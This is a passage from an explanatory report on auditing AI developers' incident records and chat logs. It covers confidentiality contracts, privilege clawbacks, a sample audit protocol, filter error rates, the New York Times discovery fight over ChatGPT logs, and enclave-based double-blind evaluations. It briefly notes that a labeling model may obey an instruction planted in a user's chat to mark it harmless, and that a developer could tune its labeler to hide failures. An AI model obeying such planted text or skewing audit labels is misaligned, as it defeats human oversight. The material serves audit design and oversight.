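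> The developer answers each request within two working days. Each working day lost to a late answer or a computer failure adds one day to the timetable. The audit report states how many days were lost and why.

The parties also need to agree on what happens to the data afterwards. The order in the New York authors' case gives recipients 60 days from the end of the case to return or destroy everything and certify that they did, but lawyers may keep court papers and their own work. A developer would prefer auditors to keep nothing, because their files might be hacked or subpoenaed. Auditors need to keep enough to defend a finding if someone challenges it a year later. Notes and record numbers are usually enough, as long as the developer keeps the originals.

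> Within 60 days of the final report, both teams destroy their copies and certify this in writing. They may keep notes that contain no protected text. The developer preserves the original records for three years.

The last clause limits later work for competitors. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. A long, broad ban protects the secrets that readers remember. But if the contract used the New York order's definition of a competitor, the ban would cover almost every employer in the field, and few good engineers would agree to that for a month's work. It makes more sense to match the ban to what each person read, with no ban for someone who saw only incident dates.

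> For twelve months, anyone who has read a technical secret may not do paid work on the same kind of system for another AI developer. Annex C lists the systems.

### Clawback and what a contract can copy from it

A clawback clause lets a party demand back a privileged document it handed over by mistake. Under the authors' order, the owner has seven days from discovering the mistake to notify the recipient and describe the document. The recipient must then return, set aside or destroy it, along with any notes that reflect its contents. The recipient can still ask the judge to order the document's release. The owner does not have to prove that it screened its documents carefully.

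An owner who gets a document back may still have waived the privilege. Under the ordinary test in Rule 502 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the privilege survives an accidental disclosure in a federal proceeding if the owner took reasonable care beforehand and acted promptly afterwards. Lawyers can argue at length about what care was reasonable.

Rule 502(d) avoids that argument. It lets a federal judge order that disclosures connected with a pending case do not waive attorney-client privilege or work-product protection. The order can apply no matter how careless the owner was, and it binds all other federal and state courts, even in lawsuits between different people. If the parties agree to the same thing without a court order, their agreement binds only them under Rule 502(e).

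A voluntary audit has no judge to issue a 502(d) order, so its contract binds only the parties who sign it. Suppose the lawyer's memo on the heart-medicine incident is accidentally included in a batch of released records. The contract can require the auditors to stop reading, return the memo, destroy their notes on it and never argue that the developer waived its privilege. But the injured man's lawyers did not sign the contract, so they can still argue in court that the developer waived privilege by showing the memo to an outsider. A 502(d) order would defeat that argument in any American court, but not in a French one.

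The developer could still argue that it had not waived protection. Many courts consider how a document got out, and a strict protocol is good evidence that the developer took care. The work-product claim would be stronger than the privilege claim, for the same reasons that helped Dow in its dispute with the tax authorities. If the audit is part of a settlement that a federal judge still supervises, the parties may be able to ask that judge for a 502(d) order, and should do so if they can.

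A contract also lacks a court's power to punish. People who willfully violate a court order risk contempt, while an auditor who breaks a contract risks a lawsuit for damages. But a contract can cover more material than Rule 502, which applies only to lawyers' advice and work product. A contractual clawback can also require the auditors to return trade secrets and private conversations.

### A model protocol for a 30-day audit

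The fictional developer of the heart-medicine chatbot has 6,000 incident records from the first half of 2026. A filter team of three can screen them in ten working days if each member checks 200 a day. The audit team of four starts reading after the first day of screening because the timetable is too short to wait for the rest.

1. **Questions.** When did staff first learn that the chatbot recommended dangerous doses? How many known cases did the developer leave out of its reports to regulators?
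2. **Records.** The audit covers all incident tickets, engineers' timelines, related conversations and reports from January 1 to June 30, 2026. Before Day 1, the developer confirms its legal basis for showing the conversations to both teams.
3. **Filter team.** A privacy lawyer leads a doctor and a machine-learning engineer. None of them works for the developer or the audit firm.
4. **Audit team.** The lead auditor works with a software engineer, a pharmacist and a statistician. Only the lead auditor and the software engineer may read trade secrets.
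5. **Legal advice.** The developer's outside lawyers remove it and list each item by date, author, recipient and reason. They may not remove a record just because a lawyer received a copy.
6. **Conversations.** The filter team removes names and anything else that the auditors do not need to judge the dose. If it cannot release a conversation safely, the doctor reports only the date, the drug and whether the dose was dangerous.
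7. **Doubtful items.** The filter team withholds private details. The two auditors named in clause 4 may view possible trade secrets on the locked computer. The referee, a retired judge, rules within two working days.
8. **Contact.** The privacy lawyer and the lead auditor exchange written messages. Nobody else on either team discusses the records with the other.
9. **Computer and notes.** The audit team works offline at the developer's office, without phones. It may note counts, dates and record numbers. The computer makes an encrypted backup every night that only the audit team can open.
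10. **Mistakes.** Anyone who sees something the filter should have removed stops reading, tells the privacy lawyer the same day and destroys any notes on it. Neither team will argue that the mistake waived a right.
11. **Afterwards.** Both teams destroy their copies within 60 days, and the developer keeps the originals for three years. Readers of trade secrets do no paid work on medical safety filters for other AI developers for twelve months.
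12. **Publication.** A separate annex sets out what the audit team may publish.

Day 1 is a Monday. Each working day lost to a late answer or a computer failure delays the later dates by one working day.

| Day | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developer | Freezes the records; supplies the numbered index and a list of its search tools and past searches |
| 2 | Audit team | Tests the computer and the backup |
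| 2–5 | Developer's lawyers | Remove and list legal advice; mark trade secrets and give a reason for each |
| 8–19 | Filter team | Screens 600 records each working day and releases a batch every evening |
| 9–24 | Audit team | Reads the released records and sends disputes to the referee by Day 19 |
| 23 | Referee | Issues the last ruling |
| 25 | Audit team | Sends the developer a draft report |
| 29 | Developer | Returns factual corrections and any remaining secrecy claims |
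| 30 | Audit team | Completes the report |

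## Screen the records and measure the errors

The filter team in the model protocol has three people and ten working days for 6,000 incident records, so it can read every one. At the same pace, a million conversations would take it more than six years. Most audits of user logs will therefore need software to do the first sort, and the filter team will have to measure how often that software is wrong.

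### From word lists to language models

Search terms are easy to use, and both sides can read the list and argue about it, but people often don't use the words on it. In *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985), lawyers searched about 40,000 documents from a lawsuit over a train accident. They thought they had found at least three quarters of the relevant documents, but on average they had found about a fifth. In the heart-medicine audit, a list of drug names would miss a man who writes about "the little white pill". It would also withhold a novelist's chat about a poisoning.

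Another kind of search, n-gram matching, looks for strings of consecutive words from a known text. It can find a copied newspaper paragraph in a chat that never names the newspaper, but it misses paraphrases. It works better for books and source code than for details of people's private lives, because those details have no original text to compare against.

Human readers understand context, but they get tired and disagree with each other. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) compared human readers with two teams that used software to help find documents relevant to a legal request. On average, the human readers found 59% of the relevant documents, and only 32% of what they selected was relevant. The software-assisted teams found 77% on average, and 85% of what they selected was relevant. Those two teams were unusually good, and privilege is a different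 question from relevance, but the results are a reason not to treat one lawyer's reading as the correct answer.

The software in such reviews is usually a trained classifier. Lawyers label some documents, and the program learns which words and patterns go with each label and scores the remaining documents. The lawyers then read the highest-scoring documents and correct the program as they go. A classifier does well on documents that resemble its examples and badly on unusual ones, such as a lawyer's advice in a chat full of jokes. It also learns the lawyers' mistakes. If they marked every message to Okafor's in-house lawyer as privileged, it would learn to withhold even messages that have nothing to do with legal advice, such as lunch invitations.

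A language model can label files from written instructions, without thousands of examples. It can flag "do we have to tell the regulator?" as a possible request for legal advice, even though the sentence contains no legal term. But a small change in the instructions can alter thousands of labels. A model may also follow a sentence in a user's chat that tells it to mark the conversation as harmless.

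The filter team can remove identifying details from a file instead of withholding the whole file. Software does this well for items with a standard form, like e-mail addresses and phone numbers. In 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model for this task, and reported 98% recall and 94% precision on PII-Masking-300k, a public set of mostly artificial text. Real chats are messier, and even at 98% recall, a conversation with ten identifying details has about an 18% chance of keeping at least one of them, assuming the errors are independent.

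Most published accuracy figures for privilege screening come from companies that sell the software, and they are often based on client files that outsiders cannot check. These figures can help a filter team choose a tool, but the team still has to measure the errors on the audit's own records.

### One million files, worked through

Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 files, of which 20,000 are protected. The filter's recall is 95%, so it withholds 19,000 protected files and releases the other 1,000. Its precision is 60%, so those 19,000 are 60% of all the files it withholds. The total withheld is 31,667 (19,000 divided by 0.6), including 12,667 files that aren't protected.

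| | Protected | Not protected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | 19,000 | 12,667 | 31,667 |
| Released | 1,000 | 967,333 | 968,333 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

The elusion rate is the share of released files that are protected, here 1,000 out of 968,333, or about 0.1%. The rate can be low even when a filter works badly, because few files are protected. Here only 2% are, so a filter that released everything would have an elusion rate of only 2%. An audit report that gives the elusion rate should also give the estimated number of protected files.

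In a real audit, nobody knows the numbers in the table, so the filter team has to estimate them from samples. Precision is fairly easy to estimate. If the team reads 400 withheld files chosen at random and finds that 240 are protected, precision is about 60%, give or take five percentage points.

Errors are harder to measure in the released files because so few of those files are protected. A random sample of 3,000 would contain about three protected files on average, and the team might find none. If a random sample of *n* files contains no errors, a statistical rule of thumb puts the true error rate below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For 3,000 files the limit is 0.1%, or about 970 of the released files. A sample with no protected files is therefore consistent with a perfect filter, but also with one that released about 970 protected files and had a recall of about 95%.

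To show that recall is at least 99%, the team would have to show that no more than about 190 protected files were released. That takes a clean sample of about 15,000 files, which three people would need 25 working days to read at 200 files a day each. The calculation also assumes that the readers recognize every protected file they see. If they recognize only 80%, the upper limit from a clean sample of 3,000 rises from about 970 files to about 1,200.

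Random sampling is also poor at finding mistakes with a single cause. If the list of lawyers omits one name, the filter might release all 300 of that lawyer's e-mails, and a random sample of 3,000 would have about a 40% chance of containing none of them. The team should take extra samples from records where errors are likely, such as the legal department's mailboxes or conversations in languages the software handles badly.

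The team can catch more protected files by setting the software to withhold files more readily. Suppose this raises recall to 99% but cuts precision to 20%. The filter would catch another 800 protected files, but it would withhold 99,000 files in total, 79,200 of them needlessly. That might be worth it for medical conversations, where each leak exposes a person, but it makes less sense for minor trade secrets that two auditors would read on a locked computer. In the protocol, the parties should set a target for each kind of record.

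### The dispute over 20 million ChatGPT conversations

The copyright lawsuits against OpenAI show how these errors can affect a real case. In May 2024, *The New York Times* and other publishers asked for ChatGPT conversations related to their articles. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) said that it compresses old conversations for storage, which leaves only a few facts searchable, such as the date. It said it would have to decompress billions of conversations to find every one that mentioned the *Times*.

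The two sides therefore negotiated a sample. The publishers proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025 and later asked the court for 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million, and the publishers accepted. In August, the publishers chose nearly 20 million conversations from a list that described each one without showing its text. OpenAI began decompressing the chosen conversations and removing names, contact details and identifying numbers.

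According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the sample covers consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024 and excludes temporary, deleted and enterprise chats. The publishers argue that the missing chats matter because people who use ChatGPT to get around a paywall are especially likely to delete the conversation, according to *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* (Belanger, 2026).

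#### What OpenAI wanted to hold back

In October 2025 the publishers asked for the whole sample. OpenAI replied that it had agreed only to search the sample. It proposed to hand over only the chats that involved the publishers. It would find those chats with search terms and n-gram matching, and use classifiers to describe the rest without revealing their text. Magistrate Judge Wang had already told the parties to use classifiers for another set of records, the logs of businesses that connect their own software to OpenAI's models.

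This time Wang ordered OpenAI to produce everything. In her November 7 *Order*, she wrote that OpenAI had not explained why the protective order and its "exhaustive de-identification" would fail to protect users. She also cited a California lawsuit in which a judge had ordered Anthropic to hand over an entire sample of five million records. OpenAI objected that Anthropic had volunteered its sample, so the judge there never had to weigh users' privacy against forced disclosure.

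On December 3, Wang refused to reconsider. She reasoned that chats without copied articles could still bear on fair use, the legal defense that permits some copying without a license. Part of OpenAI's defense is that people mostly use ChatGPT for things unrelated to the publishers' work, and the unrelated chats are the evidence for that. The next day she ordered OpenAI to also give the sample to the authors suing it.

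OpenAI took the dispute to District Judge Stein. It argued that de-identification removes the details that identify people but leaves much of what they want to keep private. A chat without a name can still contain someone's source code, trading strategy or medical history. OpenAI added that the court had let the *Times* keep its own chats with OpenAI's models confidential, although the *Times* was a party to the lawsuit and the users were not.

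OpenAI relied on a 2010 appeals court decision in an insider-trading case that stopped the wholesale disclosure of wiretapped phone calls and required a judge to limit disclosure to the relevant ones. Stein upheld Wang's orders on January 5, 2026. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI must produce millions of user conversation logs in discovery* reports that he considered users' privacy interests weaker than those in secretly recorded calls, because users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily. According to Belanger, he also found no rule requiring a court to choose the least burdensome method.

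That reasoning does not apply well to a voluntary audit. Stein was deciding whether Wang had made a clear legal error, not whether her approach was the best way to protect users. People who typed their troubles into ChatGPT also chose to share them with OpenAI, not with a newspaper's lawyers or an audit team.

#### Nineteen billion redactions

By the time Stein ruled, OpenAI had delivered the sample. The News Plaintiffs say it arrived on December 15 with more than 19 billion redactions, which OpenAI had made with an AI tool and called "intentionally robust". Wang calculated that this was more than a thousand per conversation. *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that at a hearing on January 15 she called the volume "frankly mindboggling" and told OpenAI to redo the work quickly with a lighter touch. OpenAI delivered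 a new version a week later, with about a week left to gather evidence.

Five days before the December delivery, OpenAI had told Stein that its de-identification process was not designed to remove private details that identify nobody. It may have added layers of redaction to solve that problem, but the resulting filter had very poor precision. According to MediaPost's *Publishers ask judge to sanction OpenAI*, the publishers complained that the tool had blacked out the addresses of their own websites and articles, which they needed to find the relevant chats. They say many such redactions remained in the second version.

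The publishers also say that OpenAI replaced about 10% of the conversations they had selected. It replaced more than a million because it had deleted the originals, despite a May 2025 court order to preserve chats it would otherwise delete, and another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The publishers' expert concluded that the changes left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had searched the web, which is when it might draw on a current news article.

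The publishers' July motion for sanctions describes two more datasets, of 78 million and 10 million conversations. Their total matches the 88 million older logs that Wang had ordered OpenAI to produce in March 2026. The publishers say OpenAI had stripped identifying details from the larger set by June 2023, two years before it told the court that doing the same for 20 million conversations would be slow and costly. OpenAI called the datasets incomplete and unrepresentative. In May 2026, it also said that the larger one had been available to the publishers on the training-data machine since April 2025. The publishers replied that this made no sense, since OpenAI had spent months opposing its release.

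The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations and to tell the jury that ChatGPT reproduced their work substantially and systematically. In August, OpenAI called the motion an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex.

OpenAI has since used the sample in its defense. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that OpenAI's expert searched the 20 million conversations and found 24 in which ChatGPT had repeated a text word for word, a rate of 0.00012%. The rate includes the unrelated conversations that OpenAI had wanted to withhold. If OpenAI had handed over only the matching chats, the publishers could not have checked the search or the total.

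Chance adds little uncertainty to that figure. The sample contained 24 cases, and the expected number for a sample of that size is probably between about 15 and 36. The deletions, substitutions and redactions are a bigger problem because they may have skewed the sample. Before accepting a rate like this one, auditors should ask how many of the selected records are missing, replaced or partly blacked out.

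### How a chat without names can identify someone

Details that are harmless on their own can identify a person when combined. If the man who took the heart medicine lives in a town of 20,000 people, and one in a hundred of them takes the same drug, that leaves 200 people. If one in fifty of them works at the local school, as he does, about four remain. If his wife also has depression, he may be the only one left. The actual numbers would differ because such traits are not independent, but a neighbor or a journalist might recognize him from a single chat.

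In August 2006, AOL published the searches of about 650,000 people with a number in place of each name. *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749* (Barbaro and Zeller, 2006) traced one number to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia. She had searched for landscapers in her town and for people who shared her surname. Each search revealed little by itself, but the number linked them all. OpenAI cited this example against the *Times*, whose reporters had identified Arnold.

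Language models make this kind of detective work cheaper. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave models real Reddit users' comments and asked them to infer personal attributes such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. In one example, a writer mentions waiting for a "hook turn", an unusual traffic maneuver, and the model infers that the writer lives in Melbourne. A filter that removes only names and addresses would leave that sentence in.

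*Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* calls "anonymized data" a "gibberish term" for this reason. That goes too far for an audit with a few named readers, because four auditors without phones or internet access will have much more trouble identifying someone than the public had with AOL's searches. De-identification is still useful for reducing what they learn by accident, so long as nobody treats it as permission to publish the chats or copy them widely.

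Besides deleting names, a filter team can separate one person's conversations from each other, unless the audit question requires the history. It can replace a town's name with a region and an exact age with a range, but it must keep whatever the auditors need to judge the dose. It can then test the result by giving a few hundred conversations to someone outside both teams, under the same secrecy rules, and asking that person to identify the users. If the tester identifies even a handful of them, the team should remove more detail or let fewer people read the chats.

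### Studying conversations without reading them

Developers have also found ways to learn from conversations without having staff read them. Anthropic described an early system in *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A language model summarizes each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. The system drops groups with too few conversations or users, and another model checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Analysts might see that a group of users asked for help with tax forms, but not what any of them wrote.

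Anthropic used Clio to study one million conversations with its Claude models. To measure Clio's errors, the researchers also ran it on 19,476 artificial chats whose topics they already knew, and it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Artificial chats are probably tidier than real ones, but readers get an error rate along with the results.

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports since 2025 on the work people do with Claude, uses the same approach. Its published data omit categories with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five accounts. A minimum like this offers limited protection, because someone who wanted to learn about one user could open several accounts and fill a category with invented chats. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at Google, describes a way to produce similar summaries with added random noise. The noise puts a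 mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can change the results, but makes them somewhat less accurate.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI, used automated labels for about 1.1 million messages. Software removed identifying details, and language models then sorted the messages by topic and purpose. No one on the research team could read the messages, as OpenAI later told the court, so the researchers compared the models' labels with human judgments on a public collection of chats. For a smaller analysis of about 130,000 users, they matched ChatGPT accounts to job information in a data clean room, which released results only for groups of at least 100 people.

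These systems can show an auditor how common a use is, but they are poor at finding rare harms. If the minimum group size is 15, the six conversations in which the chatbot recommended dangerous doses would not appear in the results. To find them, an auditor needs a classifier for that specific harm and a doctor on the filter team who is allowed to open the few chats it marks. Group sizes also reflect the number of users or chats rather than victims, and a single conversation can prove that a company ignored a warning.

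### When the labeling model belongs to the developer

The developer's own model is often the obvious choice for labeling. It already runs where the data are, so the chats do not have to go to another company, and it may be the best model available. But using it gives the audited company influence over what the auditors find. The company could adjust the model to overlook certain kinds of failure, or change it during the audit without telling anyone.

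An honest developer can have the same problem. If the chatbot recommended a dangerous dose because its model has wrong information about the drug, a labeler built on that model may well mark the advice as safe, and the audit would report that nothing had happened. The *Times* case shows a similar risk. OpenAI's redaction tool hid the publishers' web addresses, and whether or not anyone intended it, the error made evidence against OpenAI harder to find.

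The audit team can test the labeler with conversations whose correct labels it already knows. Months before the audit, team members could talk to the chatbot through ordinary accounts and record its replies. If 300 of those conversations contain dangerous advice and the labeler marks all 300, its miss rate on similar conversations is probably below 1%. If any of the test conversations are missing from the logs, the records are incomplete. The test works only if the developer can't recognize the accounts and the conversations resemble those of real users.

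A second model from another company provides a different check. If its weights are downloadable, the filter team can run it on a machine the team controls, so the chats do not leave the building. Suppose the developer's model marks 900 conversations as dangerous, the second model marks 800, and 720 appear on both lists. Assume for simplicity that every mark is correct. The second model found 80% of the first one's cases (720 of 900), so if the two make independent errors, its 800 cases are about 80% of all the dangerous conversations, and the true total is about 1,000. Together the models found 980, so both missed about 20.

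That estimate is too low if the models make the same mistakes, which they may if they were trained on similar medical texts. The filter team's doctor should therefore read the conversations the models disagree on and a random sample of those both marked safe. The protocol should specify each model's version and the exact labeling instructions before the first run, and the filter team should keep both so that someone else can repeat the work.

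## Compute audit answers without human readers

When the filter team's doctor opens a conversation that software has flagged, the doctor learns about a stranger's illness. For some audit questions, a program can read the conversations instead and give people only the answer. The developer and the auditors agree on the program beforehand and run it on a machine that neither of them can look inside. This works for questions that they can state exactly, such as how many conversations recommended more than a certain dose. It can't replace open-ended searches like the one in which METR's tester found the faulty monitoring setting at Anthropic.

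Computer scientists have studied the problem since 1982, when Andrew Yao described two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their fortunes. A friend they both trust could compare the two numbers, but they may not have one. Cryptographers have since found ways for them to get the answer by exchanging encrypted messages. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, argue that such methods cannot yet handle large or loosely defined tasks, such as judging what a long document says. Recent work on AI audits therefore tends to use a sealed computer in place of the trusted friend.

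### How the agreed code runs

A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), an enclave guarantees that the company running the computer cannot see the data, and that it cannot secretly run a different program and send back false results.

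Suppose the auditors of the heart-medicine chatbot want to know in how many of its million stored conversations it recommended a dangerous dose after March 3, when staff first flagged the problem. The auditors write a program that contains their pharmacist's dose limits. They test it on mock data, invented conversations in the same format as the real ones. The developer's engineers then read the program to make sure it cannot copy conversations out of the enclave. Both sides approve the program's exact text, so they must first agree on what "dangerous" means and whether a dose in a short story counts.

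Next, both sides check that the enclave is running this program and nothing else. As the enclave starts, the chip calculates a hash of each layer of software. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if even one comma in the file changes. The chip signs the hashes with a key that only it holds, and this signed report is called the attestation. Anyone can check the signature using certificates that the chip's manufacturer publishes.

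Each side compares the hashes in the attestation with those of the software it approved. If outsiders can't rebuild the software from its published source and get the same hash, they know only that some fixed program is running. Each side also sends the enclave a random number to include in the attestation, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as new.

The developer waits until then to send in the conversations, encrypted so that only this enclave can open them. The program counts the dangerous recommendations and releases one number. The enclave then shuts down, which destroys the keys to its memory.

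An enclave enforces whatever program both sides approve, so if they approved one that printed every conversation, the enclave would release them all. The parties also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. According to Trask and colleagues, the guarantees fail if the manufacturer's secrets leak, or if the manufacturer and the cloud company work together against the users.

The developer would still need a lawful basis under European privacy law, but it could more easily show that the audit exposes no more data than necessary.

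### Searching a private training set

OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes a trial with EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that builds and studies language models. OpenMined, also a nonprofit, makes PySyft, software for analyzing data that the analyst cannot see. The researchers tested whether a training set contained knowledge about dangerous biological agents. They searched for a common soil bacterium, influenza and the respiratory virus RSV as harmless substitutes for the worst pathogens.

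EleutherAI hosted more than 200,000 documents. Most were ordinary web text, but the UK's AI Safety Institute had added a non-public collection with many references to the three agents. An outside evaluator studied mock documents, wrote a keyword search and tested it on them. EleutherAI reviewed the code and ran it on the real data. EleutherAI then inspected the roughly 60 documents the search flagged and gave the evaluator only a summary.

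| Search term | Relevant documents that the search found | Flagged documents that were relevant |
|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" (the soil bacterium) | 79% | 79% |
| "RSV" | 60% | 11% |
| "influenza" | 57% | 21% |

The search did best on "subtilis", probably because writers have few other names for it. Many of the documents it missed were about products and laboratory reagents. The researchers could calculate these error rates only because they already knew which documents were relevant. An evaluator in a real audit would not know this, so OpenMined recommends that evaluators measure a search's error rates on their own data before submitting it.

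A weak search can still answer a yes-or-no question. If the data contain ten relevant documents and the search has a 57% chance of finding each one, the chance of missing all ten is 0.43^10, or about 0.02%. If there is only one relevant document, the chance of missing it is 43%. The 0.02% figure assumes the misses are independent. If all ten documents use the same unexpected name for the virus, the search could easily miss every one.

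The trial protected EleutherAI better than it protected the evaluator. EleutherAI held the data and checked the results before releasing them, so a dishonest host could have deleted documents before the search or changed the summary after it. OpenMined acknowledges that evaluators need assurance that the agreed search ran, and that it ran on the promised data. An enclave can provide assurance that the agreed search ran, but not that the host supplied the promised data.

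### From a stand-in model to Gemini

In 2024, Anthropic, the UK institute and OpenMined tried an enclave on Microsoft's cloud without risking real secrets. They used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's own model, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's confidential test questions, according to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues. Staff from the organizations read and signed all the code without seeing the test data or the model's weights, and the enclave sent the result only to the researcher who had proposed the test.

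With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest of the time writing and approving the code. The test covered just five rows and used a public model. Participants also found the technical detail hard to follow. They wanted something like the padlock icon in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure without requiring people to read the certificates.

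The first test in which both sides had real secrets took place in 2026. When outsiders test a company's model through its ordinary interface, the company receives their questions and might train the next model on them, even by accident. The usual alternative is for the company to give the outsiders the model's weights. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's weights to keep test questions secret. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) adds that evaluators' independence and results are hard to trust if the evaluators have no privacy.

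On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced that two organizations had tested its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model inside an enclave. One was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, first author of the proposal for AI Assurance Levels. AVERI used unreleased questions on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm from AILuminate, a safety test made by the industry consortium MLCommons. The other was Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which used its own private questions about harmful content in Singapore. OpenMined's software managed the approvals.

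The model and the questions entered an enclave with a single Nvidia H100 chip on Google's cloud. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) say in their announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the model's responses either.

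MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that only AVERI decrypted and graded the responses in its test. AVERI then gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score, so the public learned that the method works but not how the model performed. AVERI took no payment for the work. It refuses cash from leading AI companies, but several of them, including Google DeepMind, let it use their models for free.

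#### Code that neither side wants to show

Both sides had to approve code, but a developer's code can reveal how its model works, and an evaluator's code can reveal how it grades. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide its sensitive lines. Software then checks that the hidden lines use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data anywhere. The evaluator might learn that a hidden passage only adds and multiplies numbers, but not which numbers or in what order.

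This kind of redaction would also help with an audit of logs. The sample protocol hides the auditors' searches from the developer, but a developer that must approve a search program would normally have to read it. With redaction, the auditors could hide their dose limits and search terms while the developer checks that the program can release nothing but the audit answer.

The Gemini test only partly achieved this. Rebuilding the model's software entirely from open components would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI could not inspect all the code, and the approved list did not cover all of it. AVERI knew this and went ahead. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly. Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and used its own services to sign and verify the enclave's attestation. AVERI had good reason to think its questions were safe, but it still relied on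 Google more than the phrase "double-blind" suggests.

#### What the test did not protect

The Gemini test protected model weights and test questions, not user logs or training data. Full responses could leave the enclave for AVERI to read because they answered AVERI's own questions. Auditors of a medical chatbot's logs should receive only a count or a yes or no, a restriction the Gemini test did not try. The EleutherAI trial did restrict the answer, but it relied on the host's honesty.

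Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review the bottleneck, as in 2024, rather than computing overhead. They cite Nvidia's measurements, which show that an H100 enclave slows the work by less than 5%. They describe the next step as getting many chips to work together in one protected system, which larger models will need.

### When a language model does the reading

A language model might be able to judge whether a dose was dangerous for a man with weak kidneys, which a keyword search cannot do. Shumailov and colleagues propose a Trusted Capable Model Environment, in which a model takes the place of the trusted friend who tells two millionaires which of them is richer without revealing either's wealth.

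The parties agree on the model, its instructions, what may go in and what may come out. For the millionaires, two whole numbers go in and only the word "first" or "second" can come out. The model must retain nothing from one run to the next and have no other route to the outside. If the model output one of the fortunes, the output filter would block it.

This is weaker than cryptography, as Shumailov and colleagues admit. A cryptographic method can be proven to give the right answer under stated assumptions, but nobody can prove that a model will correctly judge every conversation about medicine, so the parties have to rely on tests of its error rate. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a working version on an H100 enclave, which adds a model from a different company to monitor and paraphrase the other models' output. Paraphrasing should make it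 harder to hide a message in the choice of words, though a plain yes or no already leaves less room for one.

#### Proof that customers get the audited model

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses enclaves to show that customers are getting the model that auditors tested. Engineers at the Huawei centre lacked this kind of proof for most of the products they examined.

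The design has three steps. If the model is too large for the enclave, the developer first compresses it inside one, and that enclave certifies that the compressed version came from the original. An enclave then runs the audit and publishes the result in a public register, with hashes of the model, the audit code and the test data. The developer also serves customers from an enclave, and each reply comes with proof that it came from the model with that audit result.

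They built a prototype with a compressed version of Llama 3.1, an openly available model, and ran 500 questions from each of three public tests. The prototype ran in an enclave without a graphics chip and produced fewer than two tokens (short pieces of words) a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics chip. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12, and scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9%. The slow speed and high cost were mostly due to the hardware, and enclaves with graphics chips, like the one in the Gemini test, should be much faster and cheaper.

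A developer would have to serve all its customers from enclaves to get the full benefit, which is a much bigger commitment than running one audit in an enclave. The proof also covers only the model, so if the chatbot's danger comes from its instructions or a faulty safety filter, those need hashes as well.

#### Auditor in a box

The 2026 design called Auditor in a box applies these ideas to a company's records. An openly available language model runs in an enclave and follows a plan that both sides have signed. The plan lists the data that go in, every program and instruction that will run, and what each side receives. According to *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, both sides must sign again to change the scope, and the enclave never evaluates a question outside the plan.

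For the medical chatbot, each week's conversations about medicines might go into the enclave, where a model would check whether any reply recommended a dangerous dose. A simple program at the exit lets out only a yes or a no, so the auditors cannot receive more than that even if the model malfunctions. The developer already has the conversations, so the plan could also let it see which ones caused a yes.

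The design might also allow audits of conversations covered by zero-retention contracts, under which the developer keeps no logs. The developer would store the conversations encrypted, with a key that only the enclave holds. A hospital could then verify that the developer checks the hospital staff's conversations for dangerous advice and nothing else. The hospital would have to agree to this, because storing the conversations is no longer zero retention.

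The model will sometimes be wrong. For example, it might answer yes because a novelist asked the chatbot to write a scene in which a character takes a fatal dose. The developer then has a fixed time to appeal by supplying more context or proposing a further question, such as whether the dose appears in a work of fiction. The enclave evaluates the appeal under instructions both sides have signed, so no auditor has to read the novel. A public record lists every appeal and its result, which would show if a developer kept rewording its appeal until the answer changed.

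Appeals correct false alarms but not missed cases, because when the model wrongly answers no, the developer has no reason to complain and the auditors have no way of knowing. It therefore makes sense to set the model to answer yes readily and let appeals correct the false alarms. So far, the design is a prototype that runs example plans in a real enclave.

### METR's request to search training data

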